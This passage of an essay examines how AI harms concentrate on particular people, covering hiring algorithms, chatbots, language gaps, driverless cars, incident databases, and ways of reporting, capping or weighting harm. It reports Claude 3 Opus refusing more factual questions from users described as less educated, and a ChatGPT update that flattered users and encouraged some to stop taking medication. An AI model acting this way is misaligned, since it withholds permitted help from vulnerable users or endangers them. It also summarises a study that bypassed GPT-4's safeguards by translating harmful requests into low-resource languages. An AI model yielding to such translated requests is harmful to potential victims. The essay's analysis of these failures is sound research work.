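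The researchers could also follow individuals, because each applicant had one identifier across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the rate of total rejection closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

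The comparison is inexact because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and recorded whether employers called back, and because the researchers had to treat similar CVs as belonging to one applicant. The pymetrics records also don't show which rejections were mistakes, since a person may be unsuited to all ten jobs.

Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models to find out whether rejected applicants had simply chosen the wrong jobs. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models. Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers also simulated applications to positions linked by shared applicants. People needed 25 such applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Applying that many times is hardest for people who have little time or need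 work soon.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Buying models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

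Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real CVs for real job descriptions. In a simulated market, each firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Employers' models can also share biases unrelated to applicants' ability. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters and nine models judged them. All nine often rewarded or penalised the same features of style, regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant whose writing tool produces a penalised style could therefore lose points at every firm.

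Excluding the same people from interviews doesn't necessarily leave more people without jobs. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues had 30 firms fill one job each from 60 applicants, so the number of jobs was fixed. When all the firms used one model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better because they could choose among several offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job under the shared model, but seven times as likely if firms chose at random. A shared model therefore hurts the people it ranks low but reduces the advantage of people who can apply widely.

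### Hard cases and shared blind spots

Errors may overlap partly because some cases are difficult for any system. Suppose 20 of the 100 applicants in the earlier example have unusual careers. Each tool has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting each of them, independently of the other tool, and makes no mistakes about the remaining 80. Each tool still wrongly rejects 10 people on average, but both reject an average of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, compared with one in the simple calculation that ignored difficulty.

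Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed language models' answers, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide shared faults. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the errors no longer looked correlated, because a question that every model got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models.

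Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of their baseline for the related reason that cases hard for one kind of system may be easy for another or for a person. Whether difficulty explains the agreement matters for finding the cause and choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change how many people are shut out or make the five applicants with unusual careers any better off.

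*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how missing data can make several models fail on the same people. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 belongs to a qualified group that a model can recognise only if its training data includes an example. A random training sample of 1,000 people contains no such example with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If three employers share one sample, there is a 37% chance that none of their models can recognise the group. If they use three separate samples, that chance falls to 5%, although each model still has a 37% chance of being unable to recognise the group.

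Cohen and colleagues prove that rerunning training on the same data can help if the errors come from randomness in the training method. If the sample contains no information about a group, more runs won't add any, and employers need more data.

### Chatbot users in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

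In OpenAI's automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. If the same rates applied to everyone in the 0.15%, the update would lower the failure rate across all users by only 0.021 percentage points (0.15% × 14 points), but about 170,000 people a week would get better answers. The real number would probably be lower, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test.

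A weekly share also doesn't show whether the same people are in crisis each week. Over a year, 1.2 million people a week could mean the same 1.2 million people in crisis every week, or as many as 62 million people in crisis for one week each. The risk to each person would be very different in these two cases.

Testers can look for unequal treatment by changing what they tell a chatbot about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short invented biographies before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated user who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The correct answers didn't depend on the biography, so it gave no reason to refuse.

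The same answer can also harm some users more than others. A strict diet plan may be reasonable for most people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2025) compared safety ratings of the same health and financial advice by evaluators who knew the user's circumstances and by evaluators who didn't. For highly vulnerable users, knowing the circumstances lowered the safety score from 5 to 3 out of 7. A test that leaves out users' circumstances would miss this harm, however many questions it included.

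### Safeguards in other languages

A user's language is easier to observe than their mental health, but a global average can also hide harm concentrated in one language. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 20% of conversations in Tigrinya and 1% of conversations in other languages. If 1 conversation in 200 is in Tigrinya, the overall rate is 1.1%.

The example of Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, comes from *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), a report for the news site Rest of World. In passages quoted in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* (Werdmuller, 2026), machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". These examples show serious errors but not how often they occur.

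Safeguards against misuse have also differed widely between languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. GPT-4 is now old, but *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026), a Jordan News summary of Chandran's report, says safeguards may still be weaker or easier to bypass outside English.

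These two failures can have different victims. A patient who reads a false translation bears the harm. If a criminal uses Zulu to get instructions for an attack, the victims may live anywhere and speak any language. Error rates by language are therefore a much better measure of who faces harm from false translations than of who faces harm from such attacks.

The people AI systems serve worst often have fewer alternatives. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online, which limits how well AI can serve their speakers. A wrong diagnosis is harder to correct where the nearest doctor is a day away. An evaluator who gives priority to the worse off would need to record what alternatives people have as well as what language they speak.

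Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa argues that the problem begins with what companies count as safety. In Chandran's report, she says they focus on deception, cyberattacks and bioweapons but neglect discrimination, exclusion and language failures. She develops the criticism in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. A company could test for both kinds of risk, but a Tigrinya speaker can't tell from a good result on bioweapons whether the medical advice is reliable.

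### Driverless cars by type of road user

Road safety statistics have long separated people inside cars from people outside them. Suppose human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars injure 5 occupants and 25 pedestrians over the same distance. Total injuries fall by 70%, but injuries to pedestrians rise by 25%.

The available data for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, do not show such a shift. A 2025 study by the company compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists. These results are evidence that all three groups benefited, though they come from the company itself and cover only the places where it operated.

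US regulators also collect reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. The reports list what the vehicle hit and the most serious injury, so readers can separate pedestrians from occupants. But a crash with one serious injury can get the same severity entry as a crash with three.

Rates per vehicle mile also don't show how risk varies from person to person. A pedestrian who crosses ten busy streets a day in a district full of driverless taxis encounters the taxis more often than someone who lives outside the city. To estimate each person's risk, researchers would need data on where and how often people walk as well as how far the cars drive.

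### What incident databases count

Incident databases cover many more kinds of AI than crash reports do, but they record information about victims much less systematically. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* divides harm into 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm. A language model uses reports from the public AI Incident Database to rate each incident in each category on a five-level scale.

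The scale measures the severity of an incident, and its categories describe the kind of harm but not who suffered it. The tracker's overview lets users filter incidents by features such as risk domain, severity and the purpose of the AI, but not by the victims' income, health or group. A financial loss spread over many wealthy customers could get the same rating as one that ruins a few poor families.

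Voluntary reporting also distorts the data. A dramatic failure in an English-speaking country is more likely to reach the database than a mistranslated prescription that nobody recognises as an AI error. The tracker warns of sampling bias and acknowledges that rating single incidents misses harm that accumulates over many events, such as the loss of jobs. Even an applicant's tenth wrongful rejection would hardly count as an incident on its own.

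In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) apply an index related to the Gini coefficient to another public collection of incidents, the AIAAIC Repository. They ask people to rank harms by severity because exact scores are often arbitrary. For each category of harm, the index measures how much the incidents cluster at a few severity levels instead of spreading across the scale. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues recommend addressing them urgently.

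This kind of concentration differs from concentration over persons. If a category contains 100 equally severe injuries, the index is the same whether 100 workers suffer one each or one of them suffers all 100. A Gini coefficient calculated over the 100 workers would be 0 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

### Records that could show a distribution over persons

A list of incidents gives only the people who were harmed and reported it. To estimate how harm is distributed, an evaluator also needs to know about people who used the system, or were subject to it, without being harmed. Other questions require further records:

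| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| How likely is each person to suffer harm? | Everyone exposed, how often, and the result each time |
| Do the same people suffer repeatedly? | An identifier that links a person's records across incidents and companies |
| Were the victims already badly off? | Health, income or other measures of well-being before the harm |
| Could many people suffer at once? | The date, the cause, and the model or component involved |

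Victim identifiers become more informative as records cover more rounds. In the earlier comparison, deployment A always harmed the same one of 100 people, while deployment B harmed one chosen at random each round. After one round, the record contains a single victim under either deployment. If the harm isn't fatal, the second round's victim is certain to be the same person under A, but has only a 1% chance of being the same under B.

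Such records are hard to assemble even when companies cooperate. Only 40% of the pymetrics applicants had reported their race, and dividing people into small groups makes chance differences more likely. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that one company may supply the data, another the model and a third the product, with little documentation of who depends on whom. If a faulty model reaches users through 50 different apps, the app makers may record the failures as 50 unrelated problems.

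Linking records about health, income and AI use threatens the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. A smaller study can avoid a permanent register by following a random sample of consenting users and replacing their names with codes. If the decisions can be repeated, researchers can run the same users' cases through several companies' systems, as Bommasani and colleagues did with one company's models. Interviews would still be needed to find harms that systems don't log, such as those that result when a patient acts on a false translation.

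## Should evaluators report, cap or weight the distribution of harm?

Suppose a company that runs a medical chatbot is deciding whether to replace its current model with a new one. One million of its users write in major languages, and 10,000 write in a minority language. The company's testers have estimated how many serious injuries wrong advice will cause in a year.

| | Current model: injuries | Risk per 100,000 users | New model: injuries | Risk per 100,000 users |
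|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major languages | 90 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| Minority language | 10 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Everyone | 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 |

The new model halves the total harm but doubles the risk to minority-language users. Anyone who sees only the total will recommend the release. To make the minority's risk count, an evaluator can report it beside the total, cap the risk to the most exposed people, or combine all the risks in a score that gives extra weight to the worse off.

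The company may also do better by using both models. If it can send minority-language questions to the current model and all other questions to the new one, expected injuries fall to 40. But managers who see only a drop from 100 to 50 have little reason to look for this option.

### Publishing the breakdown

A useful breakdown shows harm by exposure as well as by group. Suppose 1,000 of the minority-language users consult the chatbot every day and suffer half of that group's injuries. Their risk with the new model is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, while the other 9,000 face a risk of about 0.1%. A table by language alone would show 0.2% for the whole group.

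Publishing the distribution of harm leaves the final judgement to the company's managers, a regulator or the public. Blomquist's *Advice on Guidance* recommends this for cost-benefit analysis so that decision-makers can weigh changes in distribution against changes in efficiency, though estimates are hard to make for groups with little data.

The evaluator still chooses the groups and the measures, and can choose them to hide a problem. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how an evaluator can switch to a more flattering metric, or test many groupings and report only those that show no difference. In the chatbot example, if the users lived in ten countries, each with the same mix of languages, a breakdown by country would show that injuries halve in every one.

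Fixed categories make this harder. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, the economist Viscusi complains that US agencies used many different definitions of disadvantage under one equity programme, from rural residence to living near a highway. He proposes that every agency report effects for the same income groups and add other breakdowns if it wishes. That would help with regulations whose effects depend on income, but it would not reveal the chatbot's problem if minority-language users were spread evenly across the income groups.

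Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) point out in *Measuring the right thing* that reporting every available metric doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to decide which numbers make a system acceptable. They compare selective reporting to greenwashing. They propose justifying a metric in two steps instead. The evaluator first asks what purpose a concept such as fairness serves in the setting and picks an interpretation that serves that purpose, then turns the interpretation into something measurable.

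In lending simulations by Lydia Liu and colleagues, requiring equal approval rates could lead a lender to give a disadvantaged group many loans its members couldn't repay, and the defaults left people worse off. Requiring equal false positive rates avoided this. By the same reasoning, a report on a medical chatbot should compare injuries among speakers of each language, as well as how often the chatbot answers their questions.

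Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, ask evaluators to specify the harm or benefit at stake, the factors that may justify a difference and the factors that may not. A system gives people fair equality of chances if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for any two groups s and s′ and every level of d. Here F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b, s stands for morally arbitrary factors such as language, and d stands for factors that can justify different treatment. If minority-language users ask about more dangerous illnesses, for instance, the evaluator should compare them with other people who have the same illness.

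The condition covers whole distributions, so equal averages aren't enough, but it concerns only differences between groups. If the illnesses are the same, both chatbot models violate it, and the new one violates it more severely because the minority's risk rises from 11 to 67 times everyone else's. Raising everyone else's risk to match the minority's would also satisfy the condition, so the report still has to include total harm.

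Developers currently publish much less than this. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 developers' release reports for detail on seven kinds of social impact. A vague mention earned 1 point, concrete results 2, and results with enough detail to interpret them 3. The developers averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. For differences in performance between groups, Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67. These scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how good its tests were.

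Reporting on bias had also declined. One developer told the researchers about downplaying bias in the current political climate, and said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A company with that attitude probably would not voluntarily publish a table showing that its new model doubles a minority's risk.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing disclosure and evaluation between the firms that supply models and the firms that build products with them. Suppliers would disclose whom they serve and study how their design choices affect fairness. Product makers, who are closer to the users, would disclose information about those users and test for unfairness in use. The proposal doesn't prescribe a fair outcome, such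 as a minimum ratio between groups, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for one standard. These duties would get the chatbot company to look for the gap between languages, but wouldn't require it to act on what it found.

### A limit for the most exposed

A cap would require the company to act. Suppose a regulator allows at most 7 injuries a year per 1,000 people in the most exposed group, much as safety regulators limit the risk to any one worker or resident. The minority-language users who consult the chatbot daily face 5 per 1,000 with the current model and 10 with the new one, so the company can't release the new model to them.

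The evaluator needs only the worst part of the distribution to apply this rule, but that part is often the hardest to measure. If testers followed 100 of the daily users for a year, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no injuries under the current model and a 37% chance under the new one. Seeing no injuries would therefore be weak evidence about which side of the limit the model was on.

Whoever sets the limit makes the main value judgement, preferably before the results are known, since a company that has already measured a risk of 10 per 1,000 can set the limit at 12. The definition of the exposed group matters just as much, because the new model's risk averaged over all 10,000 minority-language users is only 2 per 1,000, well under the limit.

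The company could also comply by withdrawing the chatbot from minority-language users. Their risk from its advice would fall to zero and total injuries to 30, which looks like an improvement on every measure. But people who had relied on the chatbot because the nearest doctor is a day away might be worse off. The evaluator has to compare these users' outcomes with and without the service, and not count the absence of bad advice as safety.

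A softer version of the cap requires a response when the limit is exceeded, instead of imposing a ban. Hemel's *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Revesz under which agencies would report unequal effects alongside the usual cost-benefit analysis. Inequality above a threshold would trigger either a change to the regulation or measures to offset the harm. For the chatbot, this could mean keeping the current model for one language or having a nurse check certain answers.

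### One prioritarian score

Suppose minority-language users are worse off than the others, and an injury lowers anyone's well-being by the same small amount. If an injury to a minority-language user counts w times as much as an injury to anyone else, the weighted harm is 90 + 10w for the current model and 30 + 20w for the new one. The two are equal at w = 6.

| Weight w | Current model | New model | New model for major languages only |
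|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 130 | 110 | 70 |
| 6 | 150 | 150 | 90 |
| 16 | 250 | 350 | 190 |

If the two groups' well-being levels are 25 and 100, weights of 4 and 16 correspond to inequality aversion (γ) of 1 and 2. The models' ranking reverses at a γ of about 1.3.

This design requires the most information, because the evaluator needs to know how well off people are as well as their risks. The value judgement is in the choice of γ and the well-being scale, where few readers will notice it. The score is also easy to manipulate. With γ at 2, recording the minority's well-being as 50 instead of 25 lowers their weight from 16 to 4, and the new model then scores better.

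The score also doesn't penalize concentrated risk as such. If minority-language users are as well off as everyone else, w is 1 and the new model scores much better, even though it doubles their risk. Someone who thinks the doubling is unfair in itself needs a cap or a different score.

Converting harm into money adds another assumption that can decide the result. Hemel analysed a 2014 US rule that required rear-view cameras in new cars. If the value of preventing a death rises with the person's income, as the Department of Transportation assumes for other purposes, the rule had a net benefit for richer groups and a net cost for poorer ones. If every life has the same dollar value, the reverse is true. An unweighted report has the same problem if it converts injuries into money instead of counting them.

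### Adding fairness to accuracy

Developers who don't want a full prioritarian score often have separate measures of accuracy and fairness, and need some way to combine them. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that the overall value of an algorithm should be a weighted sum,

α + w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ,

where α is a constant, each u is the utility the evaluator attaches to the result on one measure, and each w is that measure's weight. The argument adapts Harsanyi's theorem by putting measures in the place of people:

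1. For each measure, imagine an agent who cares about nothing else and ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
2. Assume that the evaluator also ranks prospects by expected utility.
3. Require the evaluator to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every imagined agent is. This is an ex ante rule.

The requirement in the last step is strong. Suppose accuracy and fairness each have a utility of 0 or 1. One development plan is equally likely to produce an accurate but unfair model or a fair but inaccurate one. Another is equally likely to produce a model that is both accurate and fair or one that is neither. Accuracy and fairness each have an expected utility of 0.5 under either plan, so the evaluator must be indifferent between the plans. Someone who particularly wants to avoid a model that is both inaccurate and unfair would prefer the first plan.

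Kinney considers a similar objection, based on Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument that outcomes can matter even if everyone's expectations are the same. Kinney concedes that the objection has considerable force when the utilities are real people's well-being, but replies that nobody is wronged when an imaginary agent who cares about only one thing does badly. This reply works for a measure such as overall accuracy, but less well for "injuries among minority-language users", because a bad result there is bad for real people, and so the separateness of persons matters again.

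The theorem also proves less than it might seem to. Kinney allows a utility function to depend on several measures, so an evaluator can add a penalty for models that do badly on two of them at once. But if any such interaction can enter the sum as another term, requiring a sum rules out very little. The indifference rule also doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive. Kinney also notes John Weymark's result that a different Pareto principle, which applies only when every agent strictly prefers one prospect, doesn't require a sum.

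Kinney leaves the weights to deliberation and recommends varying them to see whose values an algorithm suits. This may help a team write down its disagreements, but the chatbot company would still have to decide how many injuries it must prevent among the majority of users to justify one more in the minority.

### Bearing a risk for other people's benefit

The basic reason to track the distribution of harm, whether by reporting, capping or weighting it, is that minority-language users didn't choose the new model and get nothing from it except more risk. They can stop using the chatbot, but only if someone tells them that it has become more dangerous in their language. Job applicants and patients whom an algorithm scores usually can't opt out.

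Economists sometimes defend totals on the grounds that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. In this example, nobody would pay the minority for their extra risk, and those who were injured would find it hard to claim damages for the change of model. About half of the 20 injuries would have happened with the current model too, and there may be no way to tell which ones.

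Human-rights approaches take this into account by asking whether harm can be put right as well as how large it is. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, adapt the United Nations' principles for businesses and assess a system's effect on each right by four features:

- scale, or how severe the harm is,
- scope, or how many people it affects and whether it is concentrated in particular groups,
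- remediability, or whether someone can correct it, and
- likelihood.

They tried this on five language models used for political journalism, using Donald Trump's false 2024 claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Repeating the claim misinforms every reader, but it harms Haitians more. An editor may catch the error before publication, but that depends on the newsroom rather than the model, so their metrics for models leave out remediability. A chatbot that advises patients directly has no editor, so the same error rate is more serious.

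The best defence of totals is that people are affected by many decisions. Anyone may be in the losing minority once, but they will usually be in the winning majority, so always minimising total harm is better for nearly everyone in the long run. This is persuasive if the losses fall on different people each time. The hiring records described earlier suggest that they may not, since more applicants were rejected everywhere than chance would predict. Speakers of a language with little training data can also expect to lose out each time. Anyone who defends totals this way therefore needs records of who was harmed, because only those records can show whether the same people keep losing.

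Totals also influence which problems a company fixes next. Suppose a safety team can prevent either 6 of the 30 injuries among major-language users or 5 of the 20 among minority-language users. The first project prevents more injuries in total, so choosing it is reasonable if every injury matters equally and the estimates are right. But if testers have fewer minority-language conversations to examine and detect only half of the injuries there, the second project will appear to prevent only 2 or 3 injuries, and it will rank below even much less effective projects.

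*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that choices about what to name and measure determine which harms get attention. An index of concentration doesn't necessarily draw attention to who bears the harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies Gini indices to AI incidents and finds that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms are the most concentrated. But like the index by Vei and colleagues, these indices don't measure concentration across people.

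### Leaving inequality to the tax system

The most influential economic objection is that safety decisions are the wrong place to correct inequality. In *The Efficiency of the Legal System Versus the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1993) argue that redistribution through legal rules is always less efficient than redistribution through income tax. Both discourage work, because people gain less from earning more, but a legal rule that favours the poor also distorts the behaviour it regulates. Replacing that rule with an efficient one and suitably adjusting income tax could therefore make everyone better off.

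Suppose each injury in the chatbot example costs its victim $10,000 and has no other effects. The new model saves major-language users $600,000 a year, or 60 cents each, and costs minority-language users $100,000, or $10 each. If every major-language user paid 30 cents a year into a fund, it could give each minority-language user $30. Each major-language user would then expect to gain 30 cents, and each minority-language user $20. Keeping the current model would protect the minority, but injuries would cost users a net $500,000 more each year.

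The objection is weaker if the harm isn't financial. No payment can compensate someone for their own death. Income tax also depends on income, not on which language a person writes in or how often they consult a chatbot. Liscow (2014) examines redistribution on grounds other than income, including cases where insurance and transfers are unavailable. Chatbot users in different countries don't share a government that could tax one group and pay the other.

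Treich and Yang (2021), in *Public Safety under Imperfect Taxation*, find that whether imperfect taxes justify more protection depends on what makes taxation imperfect. In their simulations, applied to COVID-19, imperfect taxation lowered the best level of spending on public safety.

So the tax objection is strong against caps and weights when the losses are financial, the people affected live in one country, and its government will actually compensate them. Even then, it isn't an objection to reporting, because a government can't compensate minority-language users unless someone has found out that they lose $10 each.

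### Private data and volunteered reports

Evaluators can break injuries down by language, income and health only if someone collects that information. With 20 injuries in a group of 10,000, a table that also divides people by town and age may have cells with a single victim, whom neighbours could identify. Raman, Shen and colleagues warn that transparency can do harm by exposing sensitive information. Evaluators can leave out the smallest cells, but these are also where a concentrated harm is easiest to miss.

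Alternatively, members of the public could report bad experiences with a particular system, and an administrator could combine the reports and act on the patterns, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. In one of their examples, a non-profit organisation collects reports from a bank's loan applicants, including demographic details, and checks whether any group suffers disproportionate harm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) tested such a method on real vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, and the method correctly identified disproportionately harmed groups from comparatively few reports.

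In April 2025, public complaints led OpenAI to reverse a ChatGPT update after about a week. Users had posted examples of the updated model flattering them and encouraging some people to stop taking their medication. But Dai and colleagues note that this problem affected all kinds of users and made for entertaining posts. Complaints about a fault that affected only speakers of one small language might never spread widely enough for the company to notice.

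Volunteers aren't a random sample. In *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an account of a workshop on public feedback, the "public" can mean a product's users, paid study participants or anyone who wants to report. These groups may have different concerns. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, so even a carefully designed study may attract unusual participants.

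Privacy therefore limits how detailed a breakdown can be. This objection is strongest against weighting, which needs data on each person's circumstances, and much weaker against a table with two languages and two levels of use.

### Who may set the weights

Viscusi argues that the income weights US officials adopted in 2023 and withdrew in early 2025 reflected the budget office's values rather than society's. According to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025), most of the officials' peer reviewers thought fundamental aspects of the change to distributional analysis were ill-advised. Viscusi's objection is stronger against a private company, because its evaluators don't answer to voters.

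Supporters of weights can reply that leaving them out is also a value judgement, and that governments already make some allowance for income. Viscusi notes that using one value for every life gives workers at the 10th percentile of income about 1.9 times the value implied by their own willingness to pay. He takes this as a reason not to add explicit weights, but it also shows that the public has long accepted some priority for poorer people, at least where lives are at stake.

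The objection is hard to answer if a company puts its own weights into a score and publishes only the result. It has much less force if the evaluator reports that the new chatbot is better unless an injury to a minority-language user counts more than six times as much as an injury to any other user. The evaluator then doesn't have to choose a weight, and a regulator who disagrees with the company can use the finding just as well.

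Viscusi wants more reporting of distributional effects, and distrusts claims that it can't be done. Officials told him and James Hamilton that they couldn't analyse who was affected by hazardous waste sites. The two then did the analysis for more than 200 sites, using data on small neighbourhoods.

### The cost of waiting

Limits on the risk to a minority can also delay a system that would be safer for other people. Suppose the company could bring the new model's risk for minority-language users down to the current level with 12 more weeks of work. During that time, the current model would keep causing injuries at a rate of 100 a year, compared with 50 for the new model. Over the 12 weeks, waiting would lead to about 14 more injuries among major-language users and 2 fewer among minority-language users than releasing the new model immediately.

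If the company would finish the work anyway, waiting causes about 12 extra injuries and has no long-term benefit. But releasing now may remove the pressure to finish. The minority would then suffer 10 extra injuries every year, so about 14 months after the improved model came out, waiting would have prevented more injuries than it caused.

Much of the dilemma disappears if the company can release the new model in major languages immediately. The objection is therefore strong against a cap that blocks the whole release but weak against one that applies only where the limit is exceeded. It also gives evaluators a reason to measure group risks early in development, when fixing them would not delay the release.

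### Harm that reaches everyone

Some people who work on AI safety worry most about disasters that could kill everyone. Such a disaster would leave no inequality to measure, because there would be no survivors to compare with the victims. Fleurbaey's rule even ranked the deployment that harms everyone or no one above those with a single victim. An evaluator who looked only at distribution could overlook the worst outcome, and making tables for each language takes time away from testing for it.

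This is a decisive reason to keep the total, but not to report it alone. Many disasters would kill some people and spare others. Even an extinction risk that everyone shares equally can be unfair, because the gains from taking it may go mainly to a company's owners and customers, while people who will never use its products face the same danger without being asked.

Attention is limited, though, and large-scale risks currently get more of it. Raman, Shen and colleagues find that regulation addresses safety and security more specifically than fairness, and Domino and Weedon object that talk of future catastrophes crowds out attention to people being harmed now. The two kinds of testing needn't compete for the same staff. The developer of a frontier model is best placed to test whether the model can help someone build a weapon, while the company that runs a medical chatbot can check whether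 its advice is safe in every language it offers.
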